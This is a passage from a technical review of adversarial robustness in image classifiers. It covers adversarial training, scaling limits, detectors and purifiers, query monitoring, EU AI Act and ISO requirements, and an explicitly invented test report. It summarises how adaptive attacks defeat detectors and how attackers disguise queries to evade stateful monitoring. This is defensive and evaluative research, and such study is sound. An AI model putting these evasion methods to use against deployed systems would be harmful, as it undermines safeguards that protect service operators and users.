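| 2023 | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson) | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first gain, nine points on the same network, came with the new loss. Other training details may have contributed, since averaging the weights alone added six points to PGD training in Pan and Yao's comparison.

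Extra images made the largest difference after that. In the 2020 study, the 70-16 network reached 57.14% when trained without extra images and 65.87% when trained with them. Network size mattered less, as the smaller 28-10 network reached 62.76% with extra images, about three points below the 70-16.

Synthetic images then took the place of extra photographs. A generative network produces them in the style of CIFAR-10. Their quality matters as well as their number: in 2021, a 28-10 network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 63.38% robust accuracy, and in 2023 the same design reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images directly on a transformer. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with only CIFAR-10's own images to 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic.

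Pan and Yao caution that such huge synthetic collections may weaken the separation between training and test images, which would inflate robustness scores. They also point out that leaderboard entries differ in network, training time and data at once, so a higher rank does not show that the training method is better.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether larger networks and more images could solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

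loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become, and lower-quality images increase it. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES).

The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large and had been trained on too few images. Using the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. With more computing, they then reached the record of 73.71%.

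The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. The study's record model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction is a rough guide at best, extending almost nine powers of ten beyond any model the study trained.

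The predicted ceiling is close to the 90.46% that people scored in the paper's small human study, where they also misread some of the altered images. This agreement makes a ceiling below 100% more believable. When images that no longer fit their labels are excluded, the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The model is about 17 points behind people with or without those images.

Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create images that no longer fit their labels. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, the network learns to call a deer "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks that produce only images that still fit their labels.

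### Higher scores since 2024

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model was still first on RobustBench. The runner-up was the same model with an added operation called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal values. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, apparently a new record. But removing small variations hides them from the gradient, much as rounding does. When testers used BPDA to get a usable gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the model without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for a model that scored 42.66% without the addition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, still names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

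Wu and colleagues' result is more convincing because they changed only the network and its training. Their large vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%, but it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. After 2,000 epochs of training, a smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack and the large one scored 72.17%. Training the large one for 10,000 epochs raised its score to 74.97%.

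*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust accuracy after adding a new final stage to Bartoldson and colleagues' model. This stage compares each image with typical examples of every class, calculated partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that this design hides gradients, and built an attack to get around the problem using two substitute models and Square Attack. The same tests gave the original model 74.1%, slightly more than AutoAttack's 73.71%, so they may be a little too weak. Given what happened to MeanSparse, the result should also be tested with an attack designed by someone else.

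Smaller design choices, such as the activation function, can also improve robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. For three training methods and two networks, robust accuracy was highest at a moderate bend, with a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

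### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, researchers concentrated on small networks for years. Singh, Croce and Hein improved the record in 2023 with newer network designs and a better training scheme. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on 5,000 test images, 11.4 points above the previous best. They increased the largest network from about 200 million parameters to a billion and trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web.

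Adversarial training takes less computing when most of it uses shrunken images and a one-step attack, followed by a short period of full-size images and a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the images' width and height in the first stage cut that stage's computing to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The highest leaderboard entry in Bunzel's survey has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

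### What robustness costs

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models:

| Images and L-infinity budget | Robust models, average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
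| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since the best ordinary models often use newer designs. It could still understate how much clean accuracy is lost by training for robustness, because many robust models had millions of extra training images and the matching ordinary models mostly did not. This loss has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary model.

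Whether the robust model's lower accuracy on clean images is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen, as in the cost calculation by Raff and colleagues. The average robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 87.49% of clean images and 53.44% of attacked images correctly. An ordinary model might classify 95.08% of clean images correctly but fail on every attacked one. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is better overall only when attackers alter more than about one image in eight.

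Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. With ten-step PGD it takes nine times as much, and Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

The protection also weakens against kinds of change not used in training. Training at 8/255 in L-infinity changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. An L2 limit of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change a single value by up to 127 steps. This helps explain why the model that ranked first for L-infinity in Scionis and colleagues' comparison ranked 16th for L2. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten leading models, presumably the accuracy lost when the attacker can choose the norm.

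Scale also seems to help against types of changes not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained only against L-infinity changes, yet their largest model beat the previous best L-infinity-trained models by 14.2 points against L2 changes and 12.9 points against L1 changes.

### Whether this counts as progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that a decade of research has brought slow progress even on small perturbations. They call this a "toy" problem, in which attackers' goals and limits are clear and success is easy to measure. They expect attacks on language models to be harder to handle, because researchers cannot agree on what counts as a successful one. Salvatore and colleagues likewise write that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

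The share of CIFAR-10 images that leaderboard models misclassify under attack fell from 56% for the 2018 model to 26% for the 2024 model. These gains have held up far better than those from defences that masked their gradients. But progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points from 2018 to 2020 and by 8 from 2020 to 2024, and the leaderboard had no higher confirmed score by April 2026. Much of the rise came from using more images and computing power. When Pan and Yao compared methods under equal conditions, the 2018 method with averaged weights had the highest robust accuracy, although they tested mainly fast methods and did not include TRADES.

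Rando and colleagues also respond to the argument that newer models are harder to attack. They say that failing less often on average does not make a model secure in the worst case. The CIFAR-10 figures illustrate this. An attacker who can try five randomly chosen photographs and needs only one to be misclassified has about a 98% chance of success against the 2018 model and still about a 78% chance against the 2024 record holder.

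## Can altered inputs be caught as they arrive?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy, and a company that bought its classifier from someone else may be unable to retrain it. The company can instead check or clean the inputs without changing the model. A detector flags suspicious inputs for the system to reject or send to a person. A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the model sees the input. An online service can also monitor each account for the long series of similar images used in many black-box attacks.

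### How false alarms swamp true ones

A detector typically scores each input and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose attackers have altered one input in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of altered inputs but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million inputs, 100 are altered, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, or about 105 false alarms for each altered input it catches. If a moderator spends a minute on each flagged input, finding those 95 attacks takes about 168 hours.

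Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 attacks would still leave 100 false alarms for each true one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% to leave one false alarm for each true one.

### Comparing answers before and after simplifying an image

Slightly simplifying an image can undo an adversarial perturbation, which often depends on exact pixel values, but usually doesn't change how an ordinary photograph is classified. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses this difference to detect altered inputs. It classifies the original image and several simplified copies, then compares the results. One copy has reduced colour depth, for example 5 bits instead of 8, which leaves 32 levels per colour value instead of 256. Another has median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood and so removes isolated large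 changes.

The score for each copy is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and the detector uses the highest score. Suppose the model gives an altered cat photograph 95% for "dog" and 5% for "cat", but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. This copy's score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, which is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the image.

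| Images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These detection rates combine up to eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack but only 21% of those from the much cruder fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters work best on small perturbations, and the cruder attack makes larger ones. If one input in 10,000 were altered, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 580 false alarms for each true one.

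A detector with a stricter threshold can miss most attacks. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) tested feature squeezing on ImageNet photographs at a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, and it caught only 21% of successful PGD attacks.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that searches for images the classifier gives the same wrong label before and after squeezing. It beat an early version of the detector every time. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack against a stricter version for handwritten digits, it succeeded on 68% of images, often with obvious distortion. After they cut every change back to at most 0.3, it succeeded on 1%.

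That 1% is probably too low. The attack cut back a finished perturbation to fit the limit, which works much less well than searching within the limit from the start. It also had no usable gradient through the rounding step and relied on random restarts. An approximate gradient of the kind Athalye and colleagues used might have done much better.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some used a second neural network to recognise adversarial examples, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal values. Six of the ten did much worse than expected even against attacks not designed to evade them. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack,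 it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. They usually added a penalty for being detected to their own minimum-distance attack, which then tries to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (f(x′) + g(x′)).

Here f is the attack's usual penalty for missing its target label, and g is positive while the detector finds the image suspicious. All ten detectors failed. Some forced the attacker to make larger changes:

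| Detector | Images | Average L2 change, no detector | Average L2 change, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Rarity of the internal values | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when random units are off | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

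People might begin to notice the changes in the last two rows, but on CIFAR-10 the altered images always looked the same as the originals. Blurring each image before classification stopped 80% of the attacks that ignored the blurring, but it gave no protection against attacks that accounted for it. Blurring is a fixed calculation, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. An attack on the combined network needed no larger changes than before.

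The detector in the last row classifies each image 30 times with random units in the network switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of adversarial examples from the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss so that the attack had to fool many of the randomised networks at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

Another detector relied on the border pixels of the digit images, which are almost always exactly zero and which attacks tend to change slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, original and altered images showed no such difference.

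### Detectors published in 2026

Wan and Yang's detector, VoteAlign, protects CLIP, a network that labels images by comparing them with written class names. Three small scoring functions use CLIP's internal values to detect attacks, and a separate linear classifier must confirm each alarm. At a budget of 3/255, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary images. If one input in 10,000 were altered, these rates would produce fewer than three false alarms for each true one.

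But the attacks targeted only CLIP, which is the easiest case for a detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked the classifier and detector together, testing four standard detectors based on a classifier's confidence or its internal values. Between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples got past the detectors.

Their own detector is a second network, called a verifier. It starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a budget of 8/255, the verifier caught 39% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, 42% on photographs of house numbers and 47% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. When trained without adversarial examples, it missed almost every attack.

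The verifier was trained only against L-infinity changes. Against L2 changes of up to 3.0, it caught 3% of attacks on CIFAR-10, 2% on house numbers and 62% on STL-10. That limit is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but it is relatively tighter for larger images, which may explain the better result on STL-10.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a strong detector of altered images could be used to build a strong classifier, if computing time did not matter. This holds even though rejecting an altered image seems easier than labelling it correctly.

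Suppose a system labels an original image correctly and, for every change of up to 8/255, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255:

1. Run the system on the image that arrives. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label.

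The search always finds an accepted image, because the original is within 4/255 of the input and the system accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within 8/255 of the original, since both are within 4/255 of the input. The system never accepts an image that close to the original with a wrong label, so the label is correct. The same argument works for any budget and any norm.

This gives testers a way to check published results. A detector's reported performance at one budget implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half that budget, which they can compare with the best known classifier. If a paper gives only separate error rates, Tramèr estimates the robust accuracy as at least

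1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on unaltered images).

For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier was far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of 1.45, when the best classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing implied 67% on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, when the best classifier reached 54%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. The verifier's results are more believable, because the same formula gives about 30% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier trained without extra images.

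A fast, reliable detector could exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust, because the classifier described in the proof would take too long for anyone to run. Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine settings within 4/255 of its original value, so the classifier's search could cover about 10²⁹³¹ images.

Tramèr considers such a breakthrough unlikely, because the construction needs no extra training data and robust classifiers seemed to be limited by data rather than computing power. This argument rests on experience, and Tramèr says the answer is unknown. Results for provable defences fit the theory. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector reached 37% at 8/255. These results are weaker support than they look, because unlimited computing power would clearly help with certification by letting a tester check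 every image within the budget.

### Removing the perturbation

A purifier doesn't flag inputs, so any harm it does to clean images appears as lost accuracy rather than false alarms. The JPEG compression and rounding that Athalye and colleagues defeated are simple purifiers. Newer ones use diffusion models. *FlowPure* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds random noise to the image and then has the diffusion model remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

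The amount of noise matters because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the picture. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists results for two settings of a purifier by Nie and colleagues. With less noise, clean accuracy was 91.38% and robust accuracy was 77.62%. With more noise, clean accuracy fell to 89.23% and robust accuracy rose to 81.56%.

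Other tests give much lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that robustness fell to 16.8% in a white-box test that controlled the randomness of the added noise. A real attacker usually could not predict the noise, so 16.8% may understate the protection in practice. But the drop suggests that much of the measured robustness came from the noise being unpredictable, not from removing perturbations.

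*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation into a weaker one and rarely restore the original image. It also explains why BPDA is much less effective against diffusion models than against JPEG compression. BPDA's stand-in gradient assumes that the purifier barely changes the image, but a diffusion model noticeably changes even clean images.

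Diffusion purifiers also need a lot of computation, according to *Keep It Real* (2025). *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that these purifiers reduce accuracy on ordinary images that differ slightly from the training data, especially in colour.

### Recovering the original label

A car that rejects an altered stop sign as suspicious still needs to know that it is a stop sign. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) try to recover the correct label by attacking the image again. Many attacks stop just across the decision boundary, so if a cat photograph is only barely classified as a dog, a small change away from "dog" will probably restore the label "cat". The method keeps altering the image in this way until the label changes, and it needs no training. Morimoto and colleagues found it more stable across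 attacks than methods that transform the input. They acknowledge that it works less well on images that are far from the boundary, or that an attack has moved into a class the model considered unlikely. An attacker who knew about the correction could aim for such images.

The method also assumes that a detector has already identified the image as adversarial. Because it always changes the label, it introduces an error whenever the detector flags an ordinary image that was correctly labelled. With the detector from the base-rate example, it would turn up to 105 correct labels into errors for every altered image it corrected.

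Two other correction methods from 2026, CSR and TTP, work on CLIP and include their own detection signals. CSR compares the image with a copy that has some of its fine or coarse detail filtered out, and TTP adds padding around the image. When Wan and Yang tested only the detection signals, at false-alarm rates of about 0.1%, TTP caught 95.56% of PGD attacks and CSR caught 76.55%. Against Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, detection rates fell to 59.08% for TTP and 18.55% for CSR.

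### Watching for repeated queries

Label-only attacks send many near-copies of one image, which few ordinary customers do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for this pattern in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small network converts each uploaded image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The detector then calculates the average distance between these numbers and those of the account's 50 most similar earlier uploads. If the average is too small, the service cancels the account.

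They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if one customer uploaded them all in random order. They then ran two label-only attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries per adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. A gradient-estimating attack needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, or one for every 51 queries. This is the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images and starts afresh after each alarm. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

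Chen and colleagues also designed attacks that disguised the similarity between queries. The best one succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections per success. The same attack triggered only 12 detections from a simpler detector that compared raw pixels. Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding detection completely would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500 at Google's prices. Storing the query history would cost the service at most 14 cents per customer per month.

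*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that later query-based attacks have evaded detectors of repeated queries. Attacks have also become much shorter. The one that Liu and colleagues tried on commercial services typically needed about twenty queries, too few for a detector that waits for 50. Comparing fewer images would allow earlier alarms, but keeping false alarms at 0.1% would then require a stricter threshold, which would make the detector easier to evade. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate such systems can achieve at a given false-alarm rate.

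The 0.1% figure also comes from a varied set of photographs. Stills from a security camera are nearly identical, so a customer who uploads them could trigger many more false alarms. If an attacker prepares an adversarial example on another model and uploads it once, the detector has no earlier queries to compare it with.

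## What do laws and standards require of such tests?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It will require the providers of some classifiers to protect them against such inputs, but it does not specify a test or a passing score. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, but the most relevant ones are unfinished.

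### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs. It lists adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", among these threats. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

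*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate changes. The Act puts resistance to deliberate changes under cybersecurity. A company that tests a camera system only with fog and sensor noise may have good evidence of robustness under paragraph 4 but almost none of cybersecurity under paragraph 5.

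Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of protection but sets no number. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, they must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the Act does not specify any.

### Which classifiers the duty covers, and from when

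The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

| Type of system | Examples | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Biometrics, hiring, education, migration, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
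| Safety-related AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-related AI in products under Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Not directly; each sector's own law is to include similar requirements |

Article 15 therefore does not directly cover the sign-reading cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Spam filters and general image-labelling services are not on the high-risk lists either.

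A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The 2026 changes also affect what a tester can see. If a company buys a general image classifier and turns it into a high-risk product, the original provider must tell the company about known failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. This access could allow a white-box test where the company would otherwise see only the outputs, although the regulation does not specifically require the provider to hand over the weights.

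A product that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

### What happens in one sector: machinery

Many machines use AI for safety, such as a camera that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect Article 15 and the Act's other high-risk requirements, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but they have no machinery-specific method for testing a system like the saw's camera against adversarial examples.

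### Whether the European standards exist yet

A harmonised standard is a voluntary document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks the standard against the law and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a listed standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

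The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that a classifier withstands attacks.

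The standard meant for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It has sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, stating what the attacker knows, setting acceptance criteria and documenting results. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the Commission would still have to review the standard before listing it.

Work on robustness is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a project called *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 5: Robustness* and lists no draft. Robustness was probably moved there from Part 2. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 titled "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists Part 2 as "Transparency". No harmonised standard currently sets a minimum robust accuracy.

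### The ISO/IEC series and the NIST taxonomy

The voluntary international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from ISO (2021), surveys the methods and describes a typical assessment. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

The draft of Part 3 by ISO (2025) takes a tester through the life of a system:

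1. Before development, describe the inputs the system is meant to handle and the changes it must withstand. Choose the measurements and justify a pass threshold, or set the threshold during development from a baseline test.
2. Before release, test each kind of change separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. Compare each part of the input range with its own threshold.
3. When moving the network to new hardware, check whether different arithmetic has affected the results.
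4. In use, regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds, more often for riskier systems.

The draft sets no threshold, but fixing one before the test stops a provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the score. One of the draft's methods limits how far performance may fall, which can give misleading results. With a limit of 20 percentage points, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% under attack passes, while one that falls from 94% to 70% fails, even though it classifies more attacked images correctly.

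The draft's instructions for adversarial testing are two sentences long. A tester "can" measure the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as the one-step fast gradient sign method or PGD. In ISO documents, "can" marks a possibility, while requirements use "shall". The draft does not require several attacks, random restarts or an adaptive attack. A tester could therefore follow it and report only the one-step result, even though the choice of method can decide the outcome. Pan's collapsed network, for example, resisted the one-step attack but not PGD.

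The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), whose latest edition is from 2025. It sets no test procedure or pass mark. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples fall under "evasion" attacks, which happen after training. The taxonomy helps testers to write a threat model that others will understand, and to notice threats that an evasion test leaves out, such as tampering with the training data.

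### What a usable test report contains

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page, from a German research institute, lists completed and recorded robustness tests as evidence of compliance, in the form of a yes-or-no check. A "yes" reveals little about the quality of the tests. To judge a result or repeat the test, a reader needs the following:

- The exact version of the system, including its weights, arithmetic and image resizing. Retraining the network or rounding its weights can move the decision boundary.
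- Who gave permission, and for which systems and accounts. An unauthorised test may break the law or the service's terms. If the service blocks the tester halfway through, the search may also look like a failure to find adversarial examples.
- The threat model. A score of 70% against someone who sees only labels is much weaker evidence than 70% against someone who has the weights.
- The number of inputs, their source and the mix of classes, which affects the average.
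- The allowed changes, and how people checked the correct labels afterwards, because some altered inputs may no longer deserve their original label.
- Every attack, with its loss, steps, restarts and query budget, so that a reader can tell whether the search stopped too early.
- The full robustness curve with error margins, because two models can change places at a different budget.
- What the whole system did. A changed label may still lead to a human check.
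- Retests after each fix, with a new search. Replaying the old adversarial examples shows only that the new version handles those particular inputs.

### An invented example

The product, tests and results below are invented. An online marketplace uses a classifier to find photographs of weapons, which sellers may not advertise. The system deletes photographs with a weapon score above 0.8, sends those scoring from 0.4 to 0.8 to a moderator and publishes the rest. For the classifier alone, a score of at least 0.5 counts as "weapon".

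| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| System | Weapon filter 2.3, 32-bit weights, uploads resized to 224 × 224 pixels |
| Permission | Written consent from the marketplace, for a private copy of the system only |
| Threat model | Worst case: attacker has the weights. Realistic case: a seller sees only whether a photograph appears |
| Inputs | 1,000 weapon photographs drawn at random from last month's uploads, none used in training |
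| Allowed changes | Up to 4/255 per colour value, in L-infinity, applied to the resized image in the worst case and to the uploaded file in the realistic case |
| Label check | Three outsiders viewed 200 altered photographs; at least two of them still saw a weapon in 198 |
| Worst-case attacks | Auto-PGD with two losses, 100 steps from each of five starts; Square Attack with 5,000 queries |
| Realistic attack | RayS, at most 50 uploads for each of 200 photographs |
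| Thresholds set beforehand | At least 60% robust accuracy at 4/255; at most 10% of photographs published in the realistic test |

Version 2.3 failed on both thresholds. The developers used adversarial training to produce version 2.4, and the testers ran every attack again from the beginning. A second tester designed another attack for the new version, which fooled it on four more photographs. The results count these as failures:

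| Test | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no change | 96.0% ± 1.2 | 93.0% ± 1.6 |
| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 52.0% ± 3.1 | 88.0% ± 2.0 |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 21.0% ± 2.5 | 81.0% ± 2.4 |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 3.0% ± 1.1 | 64.0% ± 3.0 |
| Published in the realistic test | 46 of 200 (23% ± 5.8) | 10 of 200 (5% ± 3.0) |
| Sent to a moderator | 58 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
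| Deleted | 96 of 200 | 146 of 200 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals and cover only sampling error. Version 2.4 passes, but the marketplace has to accept a filter that misses 7% of unaltered weapon photographs, up from 4%. Because the sample contains only weapons, the marketplace would also need to measure how many harmless photographs the filter deletes before releasing it.
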